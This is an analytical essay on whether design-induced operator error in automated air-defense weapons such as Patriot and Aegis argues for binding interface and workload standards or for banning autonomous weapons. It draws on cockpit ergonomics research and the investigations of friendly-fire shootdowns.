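# Whether design-induced error favors regulating human-machine interfaces over banning autonomous weapons

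## What design-induced error is, and how it enters the argument over autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Some air-defense systems already have settings that fit this description. Governments are debating under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) whether to prohibit or regulate such weapons, and part of the debate concerns their operators. When a weapon with automated functions hits the wrong target, investigators often find that an operator made a mistake, and then that it was a design-induced error, meaning that the equipment, the training or the organization made it likely.

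Some people conclude from such findings that states need enforceable design standards, meaning rules on how they must build, test, staff and operate a weapon. Others conclude that war itself produces the faults and that states should ban the weapons. Both camps start from an idea that psychologists developed while studying aircraft cockpits during and just after the Second World War.

### The wartime cockpit studies

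In 1943, US Army Air Forces crews of P-47s, B-17s and B-25s kept retracting the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps (the hinged wing surfaces that add lift at low speed). According to *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997), the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls sat side by side and were usually identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 transport, the controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake. Chapanis put a small rubber-tired wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the flap control, and crews of the modified planes stopped retracting the wheels by mistake. "Stopped" deserves some caution, because Roscoe wrote largely from memory and gives no counts. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022) describes the error as "virtually eliminated".

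The comparison with the C-47 is the most important evidence, because calling an error design-induced means that the same people would make it less often with different equipment, training or procedures. The operator may also be at fault. In *Designing to Control Flight Crew Errors*, the NASA researchers Schutte and Willshire describe flight decks that dispose people to err, which is about the right strength for the claim.

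Paul Fitts, who headed the psychology branch at Wright Field in Ohio, and his colleague Richard Jones gathered broader evidence by asking pilots to describe particular errors. One study covered 460 errors in operating controls. Walsh quotes its conclusion that practically all pilots, whatever their experience or skill, sometimes made such errors, and that better design and placement of controls could reduce them substantially. *Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, an undated newspaper summary of what appears to be the same study, reports that pilots operated the wrong control in half of the errors and confused flaps with wheels in one in eight. Fitts and Jones's companion report, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covers 270 errors in reading instruments and signals. The most common was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet, and again no level of experience made pilots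 immune. Fitts and Jones thought that proper design could eliminate most of these errors, but only after much more research.

Pilots volunteered these stories, so the percentages describe remembered mistakes and don't measure the error rate per flight. Fitts knew this, and in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* (1949) he presented the method as a way to find problems that experiments could then study.

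Some of those experiments had already been done for cockpit controls, and Fitts's edited volume *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (1947) collects them. Joseph Weitz taught people to pull one of four handles in response to a pattern of lights, then moved the correct handles to new positions. When the handles were identical in shape and color, people scored well below a comparison group whose handles had not moved, by about four times the standard error of the difference. When the handles differed in shape and color, the gap was less than twice its standard error, too small to rule out chance. When Weitz hid the handles behind a screen, moving them lowered scores considerably whether or not their shapes differed, though people with distinctly shaped handles still did better throughout.

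In the same volume, William Jenkins reported asking blindfolded pilots to identify knobs by touch. With one set of 22 shapes, they chose wrongly 17 percent of the time with a bare hand and 22 percent in a flying glove, but they never confused eight of the shapes with one another. In a parallel test of 25 shapes, pilots with more flying hours did no better than those with fewer.

So a cheap change to the equipment removed much of the error, and practice could not replace it. The screen and the glove, however, made performance worse even in a laboratory, away from combat. Distinct shapes did not eliminate the original mistake, either. According to Roscoe, shaped wheel and flap controls became standard worldwide after the war. But AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet, reports that in July 2018 the first officer of a Dash 8-400 airliner raised the flaps instead of the landing gear after takeoff.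 The crew happened to be using normal rather than reduced takeoff power, and the aircraft's performance masked the slip.

*Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied their classification of cockpit errors to driving and to computer use. The categories for control errors fitted well, but those for misreading instruments fitted less well. This slightly weakens the analogy from cockpits to weapons, because an air-defense operator spends much more time interpreting a display than feeling for a lever. Pilots' work has also shifted toward interpretation. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that modern crews still make the old switch and reading errors, and must also avoid confusing the modes of their automated systems.

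### Weapons, modes and the operator

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses "autonomous weapon" in the sense already given and defines two related terms. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon lets its operator intervene and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

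A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention and time the shot. It differs from an autonomous weapon only in that a person selects the target, and the machine may have done nearly all the work leading up to that decision.

In an invented example, an air-defense battery guards an airfield. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer labels each one as a friendly aircraft, a hostile aircraft or a missile, based on speed, height, course and the reply to an identification signal. The operator understands and directs the system through a human-machine interface, which consists of displays, alerts and controls. The battery has two engagement modes, settings that determine which steps the machine takes alone and which need human action. In the semi-autonomous mode, the operator selects a target and presses a button to fire.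 In the operator-supervised mode, the battery fires at anything labeled a missile unless the operator stops it.

Suppose a friendly jet returns with a broken transponder, and the computer labels it a missile. In the semi-autonomous mode, an operator who trusts the label selects the jet and fires. In the supervised mode, the battery fires because an operator who sees no warning does not intervene. Both operators show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) call the first mistake an error of commission, where a person follows a wrong direction from the automation, and the second an error of omission, where a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. An operator could also misremember the mode and wait for a request to fire that never comes.

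The number of labels an operator can check depends on workload, the demand that tasks place on the operator's time and attention. If a proper check takes ten seconds and a real missile would arrive in a minute, the operator can check six objects. With twenty on the screen, most of the labels go unchecked.

Suppose also that the computer mislabels one friendly aircraft in a hundred, and that an operator with time to look catches nine mislabels out of ten. Then the battery fires on one friendly aircraft in a thousand. An operator who accepts every label brings the figure back up to one in a hundred, although a human still sits at the controls. (The numbers are made up, but the problem is real: US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.)

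### The argument for design standards

The argument for regulation runs as follows.

1. Failures of these weapons come largely from design, training and organization.
2. Designers, trainers and commanders can change those causes.
3. Binding standards would get them to do so.
4. Therefore standards are a better remedy than prohibition.

Premise 1 has good support as long as it includes the word "largely". Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organization, and illustrate each with cases. The Department of Defense counts human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of weapon failure, but it also lists software errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations, so some targeting errors will have little to do with the operator.

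The wheel and the wedge are the classic evidence for premise 2, and Kahn and colleagues call automation bias a tractable problem, since each level at which it arises is also a place to intervene. Fitts gives a statistical reason to begin with the human part of a system. If the errors of the components are uncorrelated, their variances add:

σ²(total) = σ²(machine) + σ²(human)

In his example, the machine contributes an error of 10 and the human an error of 50, for a total of √(100 + 2500), or about 51. Eliminating the machine's error would lower the total only to 50, or by 2 percent, while halving the human error would lower it to about 27. Spending money on a better radar may therefore reduce the total error very little if the operator cannot read the screen.

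Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, offers a civilian illustration of premise 3. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US road-safety regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes in which drivers had reportedly been using Autopilot. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver played an apparent role, and concluded that the design did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent out software with more prominent alerts and stricter checks. Here a regulator found a design-induced error, and the manufacturer then changed the design across a whole fleet. It is unclear whether the change worked, since drivers could ignore parts of it and the regulator opened a new investigation in April 2024.

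The conclusion does not follow from the first three premises. They establish that standards would reduce errors, but a ban might reduce them too. Preferring standards also requires believing that the weapons do something worth keeping, such as stopping a salvo of too many missiles for people to handle one by one, and that this benefit makes the remaining errors acceptable. The Department of Defense includes this judgement in its definition of minimizing failure, which means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and does not mean never engaging. Someone who thinks no such level is acceptable can agree with all three premises and still want a ban.

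### The argument for a ban

The rival argument accepts premise 1, and may even insist on it. It then goes differently.

1. Failures of these weapons come largely from design, training and organization.
2. In war, either the people responsible cannot change those causes enough, or no standard will make them do so.
3. Therefore prohibition is a better remedy than standards.

The argument's second step contains two separate claims, and someone defending the argument needs only one of them. The first is about people and machines. A designer can fix a confusing lever once because the lever stays the same. In the air-defense example, the enemy controls both causes of the overload, which are the number of objects in the sky and the speed of the attack. A better display might cut the ten-second check to five seconds, and the enemy might respond with twice as many decoys.

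Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that time constraints, workload and stress can worsen or reduce automation bias, but they leave these factors outside the scope of their study. They therefore base the word "tractable" mainly on the factors that war disturbs least. They also warn that mishaps remain possible, especially under stress, even in organizations that have worked to reduce the bias. Roscoe adds an old finding from engineering psychology, that people are poor at keeping watch. This is a problem for the operator-supervised mode, where keeping watch is most of the job.

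The other claim, about institutions, is that an army in a hurry skips a remedy that already exists. The B-17 can serve as an example. UX Magazine's *Pilot Error, Chapanis and the Shape of Things to Come* describes how the Army rushed the bomber into service in 1941, as the war effort intensified, and the early models then suffered embarrassing and fatal accidents.

The B-17 also supports the other side, because wartime haste did not prevent its repair. Chapanis found the fault during the war, and the wheel and wedge were added to the controls as a quick fix before it ended. But this repair was unusually easy, because it cost almost nothing, did not slow the aircraft down, and saved bombers that the Army wanted back. A rule that made a battery hold fire while its operator checked a label would require a much greater sacrifice, since the delay could lead to the loss of the airfield.

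### From a cause to a remedy

The finding that design caused an error leaves the choice of remedy open. Fitts's arithmetic is a good example of this. If the human part of the system contributes most of the error, one response is a better interface. Another is to take the operator out of the system and let the weapon act alone, which is roughly the opposite of what either camp wants. The equation does not favor one over the other. (Removing the operator would also leave the errors of whoever chose the mode and drew the limits of the defended area.)

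The choice of remedy depends on whether anyone can change the cause of the error under the conditions in which soldiers will use the weapon. Testing the battery with a rested crew and three objects on the screen is poor evidence of how a crew will perform with twenty objects at four in the morning. The answer can also differ between parts of one system. An ambiguous mode indicator is like the flap lever, in that a manufacturer can redesign it in peacetime. But if an attack happens too fast for people to check, there may be no change to the interface that fixes the problem.

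Interface regulation also depends on enforcement. The car regulator had crash data, legal powers and a manufacturer within its reach. A weapon's maker and its user may answer to the same government, which may have reasons to keep accidents secret. But a government at war that would ignore a rule about displays and staffing might ignore a prohibition too, so the case for a ban depends on showing that it would hold up better under the same pressure. Perhaps it would, because it is easier to tell whether a weapon is absent than whether its screen is poorly designed. That advantage may disappear, though, if a permitted weapon differs from a prohibited one only in a software setting.

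The definitions create another difficulty for a ban. If states prohibited autonomous weapons, the battery would lose its operator-supervised mode but keep its semi-autonomous mode, with the same screen, labels and overloaded operator, who could still select the friendly jet and fire. The ban would remove the errors of omission that led to a launch in the supervised mode, but not the errors of commission. It might even cause more errors of commission, because every shot would need a decision from someone who has no time to make it. Anyone who supports a ban because of design-induced error therefore has reason to want standards for the semi-autonomous weapons that the ban would leave in service.

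## What investigations of air-defense shootdowns found

The battery in the example above is a simplified Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system. Patriot's semi-automatic mode corresponds to that battery's semi-autonomous mode, and its automatic mode to the operator-supervised one. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, a US Navy F/A-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen. The F/A-18 case is more instructive because it happened while a precaution that Patriot units had adopted after the Tornado shootdown was in effect.

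### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, and had just begun to descend. Patriot's computer classifies objects partly by how they fly, and the descent fitted its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an identification signal and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and their rules of engagement let them fire in self-defense. They fired, killing the pilot and the navigator.

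Much of this resulted from conditions the crew had not chosen. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter, to match the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit may not have displayed a warning. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighboring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. (The board calls this "autonomous" operation, but the term does not refer to automatic firing.) The battery also had no codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power would presumably have answered neither signal.

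The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The board listed eight contributory factors. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command gave a shorter explanation, in which the transponder failed, Patriot misidentified the jet, and the crew followed existing procedures. The two explanations are compatible but suggest different fixes. A working transponder would have prevented this shootdown, and tighter criteria or a slower crew might also have prevented it. When several causes are each necessary, investigators can't easily identify the main one.

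It remains uncertain how much time the crew had. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied both shootdowns for the Army, puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). He and the British board may have measured from different points, but the difference matters because a crew with a minute can wait to see whether the label changes, which is mostly impossible in ten seconds.

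The other is the engagement mode, which the Ministry of Defence does not give, though it describes the crew as launching the missile. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement on a wrongly identified track. Since Hawley places the F/A-18 shootdown in automatic mode, the Tornado shootdown was probably an error of commission by a person who had the final decision.

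### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a second look before Patriot fired at anything. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that units left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could select a track to engage but could not fire on it.

It helps to write out what an automatic launch against a ballistic missile required:

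launch = (computer classifies a track as a missile) AND (a launcher is ready) AND (no operator stops it)

The launchers are normally kept ready, so a launch starts when the computer classifies a track. If the launchers are on standby when the computer classifies a track, the launch starts when someone makes a launcher ready. Making a launcher ready had therefore become equivalent to firing, but the action was still called by its old name.

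On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile, which by Hawley's account was a false track caused by radar interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare to engage. The director either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker but found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead.

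So an order that meant "prepare" in ordinary English worked as a command for the machine to fire. This is about as clear a case of design-induced error as the identical wheel and flap switches, except that the people who created the conditions for this error were trying to restore human control.

Central Command gave a different account. In a summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command said that two Patriot batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the command center then ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the same summary more closely, though it is weaker evidence because it is an unofficial copy of a news story. It reports that the center violated proper procedures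 by ordering the battery "to launch status". That wording fits Hawley's version of the order.

The disagreement over what the radar detected is harder to settle. Hawley himself wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the F/A-18. A reporter quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database remembered screens showing missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labeled as missiles, so both kinds of error seem to have occurred during the war. In either case, the second battery's report was weaker evidence than the people in the command center thought, because batteries with the same design and electromagnetic surroundings may not make their mistakes independently.

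An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted and attributed it to hindsight. Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was planned.

The Army later replaced the standby practice with a feature called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that operators must explicitly consent to an engagement before the system fires. This gives crews the second look they had wanted from standby, without the ambiguous order. Hawley gives no figures on how often the feature has prevented a mistaken launch.

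### Two engagements out of eleven

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. This is the source of the friendly-fire rate of 18 percent that Hawley and others cite. (The figure counts engagements, and one engagement can use more than one missile.)

Eleven engagements is a very small sample, so the exact 95 percent confidence interval for two in eleven runs from about 2 percent to 52 percent. That interval also assumes the engagements were independent, but the F/A-18 was shot down under a procedure adopted because of the Tornado shootdown. The 18 percent rate comes from one short campaign and is a poor forecast for any other.

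The friendly-fire rate per engagement also depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft are flying. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missile engagements. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. With only nine missiles to engage, the batteries would have had to make fewer than one such mistake per 450,000 sorties to keep friendly fire to one engagement in a hundred. These figures are rough because not every sortie passed near a battery, but they show why a small error rate per sortie produced a large one per engagement.

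The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. In a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, the same equipment and crews would have had a much better record. The board recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the identification system, which had performed very poorly in many exercises, though no one had found the resolve to fix it.

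The board still judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the attacking missiles caused damage or deaths. Anyone proposing to remove the automatic mode has to account for those nine engagements as well as the two mistakes.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air defense chief, asked how operators could be vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and fall reading inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

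In a 2007 report, Hawley traces the shootdowns to problems that began years before the war. Designers automated functions and left the remaining tasks to operators without establishing whether people could do them. Operational tests showed that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but training and procedures did not reflect this. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War then encouraged people to trust it. Training consisted largely of drills, so crews became good at routines and mistook this for readiness. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry concluded that crews with so little training should not be operating such a lethal weapon.

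Hawley puts little of the blame on the crews, who did what the Army had taught them to do. He thinks an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to. This part of his diagnosis favors regulation, because an army can lengthen training and keep crew members in their jobs longer.

By 2017 Hawley had become more pessimistic. He doubted that he knew what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. People are poor at keeping watch, and they also struggle to maintain the broad picture of events they would need to intervene well. In many respects, it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If that is right, better training would reduce errors, but no training standard could eliminate them.

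The Army's experience after 2003 is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Trainers added incidents like those in Iraq to training and taught operators to query the computer's classifications, and the Army added oversight to engagement decisions. Yet Hawley reported that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new Patriot software, and similar incidents were still occurring in tests a decade later. However, the crews in the 2006 test had not met their training objectives, and Hawley complained in Armed Forces Journal that units could now get extra training equipment but the Army had done little to change how it taught people to use it. Because the Army never tried the full remedy, its failure to solve the problem doesn't show whether the remedy works.

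The diagnosis warrants some caution because Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, and his team worked backward from two known accidents without comparing them with cases where crews had held their fire. But the Defense Science Board also criticized the operating philosophy and the training, and the British board independently criticized the instruction to fire early and trust the system.

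Hawley would keep automatic modes because he thinks armies clearly need them in a saturation attack, when many ballistic missiles arrive together. But he wants armies to use them sparingly, with expert crews who assume that the machine can be wrong.

### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the combat system the US Navy uses to defend its ships. The two have much the same modes. Operators can identify tracks themselves, or they can let the system identify tracks, pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire automatically while a person retains the power to stop it. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy preferred human decisions and assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, which they could do manually even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode.

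A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that their identification equipment might be malfunctioning, but also told them that if time was short and they could not get a correct reply, they must assume the contact was an enemy. A crew following that advice in the Tornado's case might well have fired too.

Because the machines were so alike, the technology did not determine either service's controls. This supports the premise that commanders can change the causes of error. It also gives some support to binding rules, because an armed service left to decide for itself may trust the machine.

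The comparison does not show that the Navy's choice was safer. Kahn and colleagues give no error rates for either system, and Patriot's ballistic missile targets left little time for a team to confer. The Navy's approach failed in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes misread correct information from Aegis and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Someone drafting a standard would want to prevent both kinds of mistake, but a display or procedure that makes operators more skeptical of the machine may also lead them to reject correct information.

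### The Gettysburg and Kuwait

Aegis was involved in another mistaken shootdown the month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18F over the Red Sea as it came in to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes extensively from the Navy's investigation. The ship's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the carrier group. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Gettysburg then fired at a second F/A-18, but the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

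The Gettysburg's identification equipment had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the people on watch did not know it was not working that night. Link 16, the data link that lets ships and aircraft share their positions, was performing badly. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. Other people's calls to cease fire went unheard or unheeded. The ship had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

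The summary of findings in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion across the group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the 152-page investigation, describes a long pattern of equipment failures as well as rushed training. Equipment belongs among the causes, since a Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ, that the identification problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis.

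Still, a person decided to shoot, and nothing in the quoted findings suggests that Aegis fired by itself. The investigators held the captain responsible and found the decision wrong given all the information available, but accepted that the captain had lost track of the situation and that the team could not help. The machine contributed because it failed to provide information that would have identified the jets and did not make that failure obvious to the people on watch. The Tornado's crew had been in a similar position 21 years earlier, flying with a failed transponder and no warning light.

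Three US F-15Es were lost over Kuwait in March 2026. Their loss would be evidence about automation, for either side of the argument, only if an official finding established what fired on them, what mode it was in, and what the operators saw.

### What each remedy would have changed

A ban on autonomous weapons would have removed Patriot's automatic mode, which would very likely have saved Nathan White, because readying a launcher would no longer have caused it to fire. The ban would probably not have saved the Tornado's crew, and it would not have helped the aviators the Gettysburg shot at. Patriot crews would also have had to engage nine ballistic missiles in a less automated mode, and Hawley considers such engagements too complex and fast for direct human control.

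Design standards could plausibly have addressed the fault in every case, for example by requiring tighter classification criteria, a consent switch, or an alarm for dead identification equipment. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended modifying the aircraft so that every kind of transponder failure would trigger a cockpit warning. But investigators identified these fixes when they already knew where the fault lay, and a regulator would have to write the standard beforehand. The standby practice suggests that this would be difficult. People who had correctly seen that automatic firing was dangerous devised that safeguard within days, and it helped cause the next shootdown. A rule that required only a human action before launch might have allowed that practice.

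According to Hawley, systems such as Patriot had already operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that no one had clearly defined. The requirement had little effect on their design or use, and people claimed to meet it by having someone sit at the console. To do better, standards have to specify things a tester can check, such as whether operators can tell which order will cause a launch.

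After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defense, without its specific approval. Patriot units launched no more interceptors, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so it is unclear whether the restriction would have kept them from stopping an attack. The order does show that a military at war can quickly impose a severe limit on a weapon.

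The Air Force had a strong motive, though, because Patriot was killing friendly pilots. The victims were also friendly in all the other investigations except that of the Vincennes, and an armed service may be slower to examine or restrict a weapon when the people it kills by mistake are foreign civilians. The investigations also begin with a shootdown, so they leave out crews who correctly overruled the machine or correctly trusted it. They can identify faults worth fixing, but estimating how many deaths a standard or ban would prevent would require records of the engagements that went well.

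## The case for binding standards on interfaces, workload and engagement modes

An order with a hidden effect caused the loss of the Navy F/A-18 in 2003, and identification equipment that failed without the watch noticing contributed to the loss of another in 2024. Both faults existed before the crews made their mistakes, and someone looking for them could probably have found them. Supporters of binding standards want the law to require checks for such faults.

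Such a law would mostly bind procurement officials and contractors rather than operators. Ding (2024) examined four cases: the Vincennes, the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, and the software used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. In each case, decisions about software by senior procurement officials and contractors were central to how the software increased the risk of an accident. A rule that applies before purchase would govern those decisions directly, while even yearly retraining of crews would leave them unchanged.

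Armed services also have a selfish reason to accept standards. Hawley's *Controlling armed robots* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) predicts that accidents with armed robots will shock military leaders into imposing rules so restrictive that they remove the weapons from combat, much as the Air Force did with Patriot. Standards that help prevent such accidents could let a service keep its automatic modes.

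Standards can also cover weapons that a ban on autonomous weapons would not. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes extra oversight for any military system that needs machine learning to function and uses it to help decide, or advise on, the use of lethal force. These systems include software that suggests targets for a person to approve. Governments would test them in unfamiliar conditions, audit their failures and keep monitoring them after deployment.

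Whether a ban would miss these weapons depends on its wording. Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, argue that someone who presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control. A treaty against weapons without meaningful human control could therefore cover a weapon used in semi-autonomous mode by an overloaded operator. But negotiators would then have to specify how much information and time the operator needs, and their answer would closely resemble a design standard.

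States that reject prohibition may find standards easier to negotiate. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, think that negotiators are more likely to agree on kinds and levels of human control than on where automation ends and autonomy begins. UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes human-machine interaction during use as one of three widely recognized ways to limit these weapons in practice. (The others are limits on the weapon itself and on where forces use it.)

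That falls short of a state agreeing to be bound. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect governments to resist regulating alone because they fear losing an advantage. They propose a standing international body whose members would agree on tests and run them with their own personnel, without disclosing sensitive details. Membership would be voluntary, which is presumably much of the proposal's appeal, and a binding standard would lack that appeal.

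### Meaningful human certification

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who once flew F/A-18s for the US Navy, argues for certification over a ban in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). She thinks "meaningful human control" is too vague to be useful, because it could mean launching a weapon from thousands of miles away or watching it until impact with the power to abort. Either way, people often have to judge poor information quickly, which they do badly. In 1994, US F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. One government investigation counted 130 contributing human errors.

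Cummings would focus on "meaningful human certification" before anyone fires. A senior decision maker would certify that a target is legitimate and specify under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed service buying the weapon would also have to prove that it identifies targets and respects the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances, and that it has safeguards against hacking. They would certify this to international standards that did not yet exist. Manufacturers would lose their US indemnity for battlefield accidents.

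These two certificates would catch different mistakes. In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates. Better target recognition in the bomb would not have corrected the coordinates, so the remedy was to certify the target. The Black Hawk shootdown was an identification failure, which the weapon's own certificate covers. In 2019 Cummings thought the Tomahawk cruise missile already passed this test against well-mapped buildings, but weapons using machine learning to find moving targets did not.

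She also acknowledged that engineers did not know how to test such weapons for every kind of error. Even a good test would require many trials. If a weapon makes no mistakes in n independent trials, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties in 2003, so testers would need about 60,000 flawless sorties, simulated under conditions resembling those of the next war, to show that a successor does better.

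Cummings's proposal is an awkward basis for arguing for better interfaces. She would certify the target and the weapon, but not the operator's interface. She also thinks commanders would be obliged to use a weapon that proved better than people at identifying targets. Someone who wants to keep the operator can still apply her burden of proof to the crew and the machine together.

### The five-second window

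In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress pass a law requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission made it necessary, provided they notified Congress. The law would also exempt defensive systems that must act without delay.

ARI also proposes certifying AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. Developers would have to show that a system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. They would also supply a model card listing gaps in the training data, the conditions in which the system was validated, its known failures, and the uses for which it should not be fielded. ARI gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis system, whose early training data came only from the Middle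 East and Afghanistan. Maven was of little use in Ukraine after Russia's invasion until its developers added satellite images from there. With a model card, users could have known about this gap in advance.

The five-second rule is meant to make human approval the default and to put the burden of justification on anyone who wants to remove it. To do that, the statute would have to say that an operator's silence doesn't count as approval. Otherwise, a weapon could announce a target, wait five seconds and fire unless someone stopped it, which would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

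Citing two studies, ARI argues that people need at least roughly three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven. The five-second figure is the midpoint of that range.

In one study of drivers, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of highway traffic lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a map of the road and judged their speeds relative to their own car. Participants' counts of the cars stopped improving noticeably after about 7 seconds and their placement of them after about 12, but their speed judgements were still improving at 20. Lu and colleagues concluded that no single lead time suits every situation, because the time needed depends heavily on the traffic. They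 also thought they might have underestimated that time, since their participants were alert and knew what the task would be.

The other study, Bryant and Smith's (2011) *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, does not support five seconds because it did not analyze response times. Volunteers played an infantry soldier deciding whether to shoot at simulated figures. When a handheld map showed friendly positions ten seconds late, they shot at many more friendly soldiers, and telling them about the lag did not help. The warned trials always came after the unwarned ones, so this was not a perfect test of the warning. The result is still useful to a regulator because it suggests that a label reading "data may be delayed" may be a poor substitute for current data.

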